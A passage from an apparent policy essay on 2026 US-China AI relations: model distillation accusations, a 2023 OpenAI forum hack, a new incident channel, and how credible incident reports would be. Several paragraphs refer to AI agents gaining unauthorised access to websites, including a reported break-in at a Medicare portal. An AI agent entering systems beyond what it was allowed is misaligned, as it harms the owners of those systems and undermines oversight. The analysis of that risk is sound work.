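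So a sudden advance by an American company made both governments more willing to talk, whereas many wargame players and scenario authors would have expected the government that was behind to consider sabotage. One reason may be how the leaders judged the race. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thinks Trump's confidence in America's lead gave him more room to approve discussions. China was also close enough to hope to catch up, according to Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official cited by VOA.

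How close depends on the measure. Huxiu cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, in which the best American chatbot scored 1,503 points and the best Chinese one 1,464 in a ranking based on people's preferences between pairs of answers. The standard formula for such rankings turns a gap of 39 points into a chance of

1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56

that a person prefers the American answer. A lead that small in conversation is compatible with a large lead in hacking or in automated research. But it shows how two well-informed governments could disagree about who was ahead, and by how much, before anyone had made a move.

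### Copying the answers

The public accusations of theft in 2026 mostly concern distillation, training one model on the answers of another. The copier can imitate some of the original model's abilities without obtaining its weights. Companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones, so the dispute is about whether the copier had permission.

In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese firms, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, of creating more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI warned Congress about DeepSeek in a letter dated 12 February. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* notes that critics have widely accused the same American developers of training on other people's work without permission.

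The US government joined the accusations on 8 September, when its agencies named six Chinese companies and alleged copying on an industrial scale, possibly with the Chinese government's knowledge, according to IBTimes UK's *US Names Six Chinese AI Firms* (2026). In the AI 2027 scenario, the president responds to the theft of a model by ordering cyberattacks. Twelve days after the real accusation, Chinese and American negotiators met for eight hours in New York and agreed to work on an AI dialogue. Huxiu reports that the American side kept chip export controls off the agenda.

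Distillation is probably less likely than weight theft to provoke a sharp response, because it happens gradually. Sixteen million exchanges come to about 670 per account, spread over time and mixed with ordinary use, so there is no single moment when the model is taken. The only event with a clear date is the accusation, and the accuser chooses when to make it. A government that wanted a summit to succeed could have withheld the accusation. Washington published it less than three weeks before a summit, which suggests that it did not expect the accusation to wreck the talks.

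A more serious intrusion in 2023 also failed to become a crisis. A hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their work, but did not reach the code used to build its models. OpenAI never told the FBI, and the public learned of the intrusion later from the New York Times, according to The Daily Beast's *OpenAI was Hacked But Never Told FBI*. An employee, Leopold Aschenbrenner, had warned the board that adversaries such as China might get in too. When OpenBrain suffers a theft in AI 2027, it tells the White House at once. A real company might first spend some weeks deciding whether it had anything to report, and the president would have no decision to make until the company reported the theft.

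### A channel for incidents

At the end of a summit in Washington on 25 September, the US and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a communication channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' versions of the text. The main difference is that the White House writes "SI", for super intelligence, where Beijing writes "AI".

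The summer's incidents may have made a US-China agreement on AI easier to justify, but they did not start the process. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported in July that the two countries had agreed on new AI safety talks at the May summit, before either break-in was public. An American official was already speaking of a channel that month. Huxiu's article suggests that the cargo ship incident prompted the New York talks, since CNN's story appeared two days before them, but it concedes that neither government has linked the two.

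RAND's players in Robot Insurgency wanted officials to set up a back channel to Beijing before they needed it. The US and China were still building one in November. According to Report's *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it as a direct line on which each country would quickly notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models.

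Nobody had publicly defined a serious incident. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely case was an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in the other country. The Medicare break-in would have qualified by that standard if the portal had been Chinese. Chan expected a higher threshold, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. That would exclude the small intrusions that might show a pattern, but a low threshold could produce more reports than officials could handle, given that OpenAI alone had more than 100 organisations to notify.

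Triolo adds that each country would first have to make its own companies report to it. The Australian timeline shows why, since OpenAI did not tell the victim of the Medicare break-in for four weeks after recording it. If the portal had belonged to a Chinese ministry and the US government had been equally uninformed, American officials on the line would have had nothing to pass on and might have denied a real attack.

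Even a prompt call has to be believed. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists and quoted by The Straits Times, doubts that either government could currently assure the other that such an intrusion was not deliberate. An attacker would also claim an accident. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese officials put the chance of an accident at 40 per cent. An honest government always calls to explain, and a dishonest one does so nine times in ten. After the call, the chance of an accident is

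0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.9) ≈ 43 per cent,

so the call has changed almost nothing. If the caller also hands over the agents' records, and an attacker could fake convincing records only one time in ten, the figure rises to 88 per cent.

Delangue asked OpenAI, a company in his own country, for the complete records, and Chinese investigators would want at least as much. But the records could reveal how an American laboratory tests its best unreleased models and what those models can do, at a time when Washington is accusing Chinese firms of copying them. Triolo expects the channel's durability to depend on how it protects sensitive information. The two governments could agree on a limited set of records to share, or on outside experts whom both trust to read the rest. Either would be much easier to arrange before an incident than during one.
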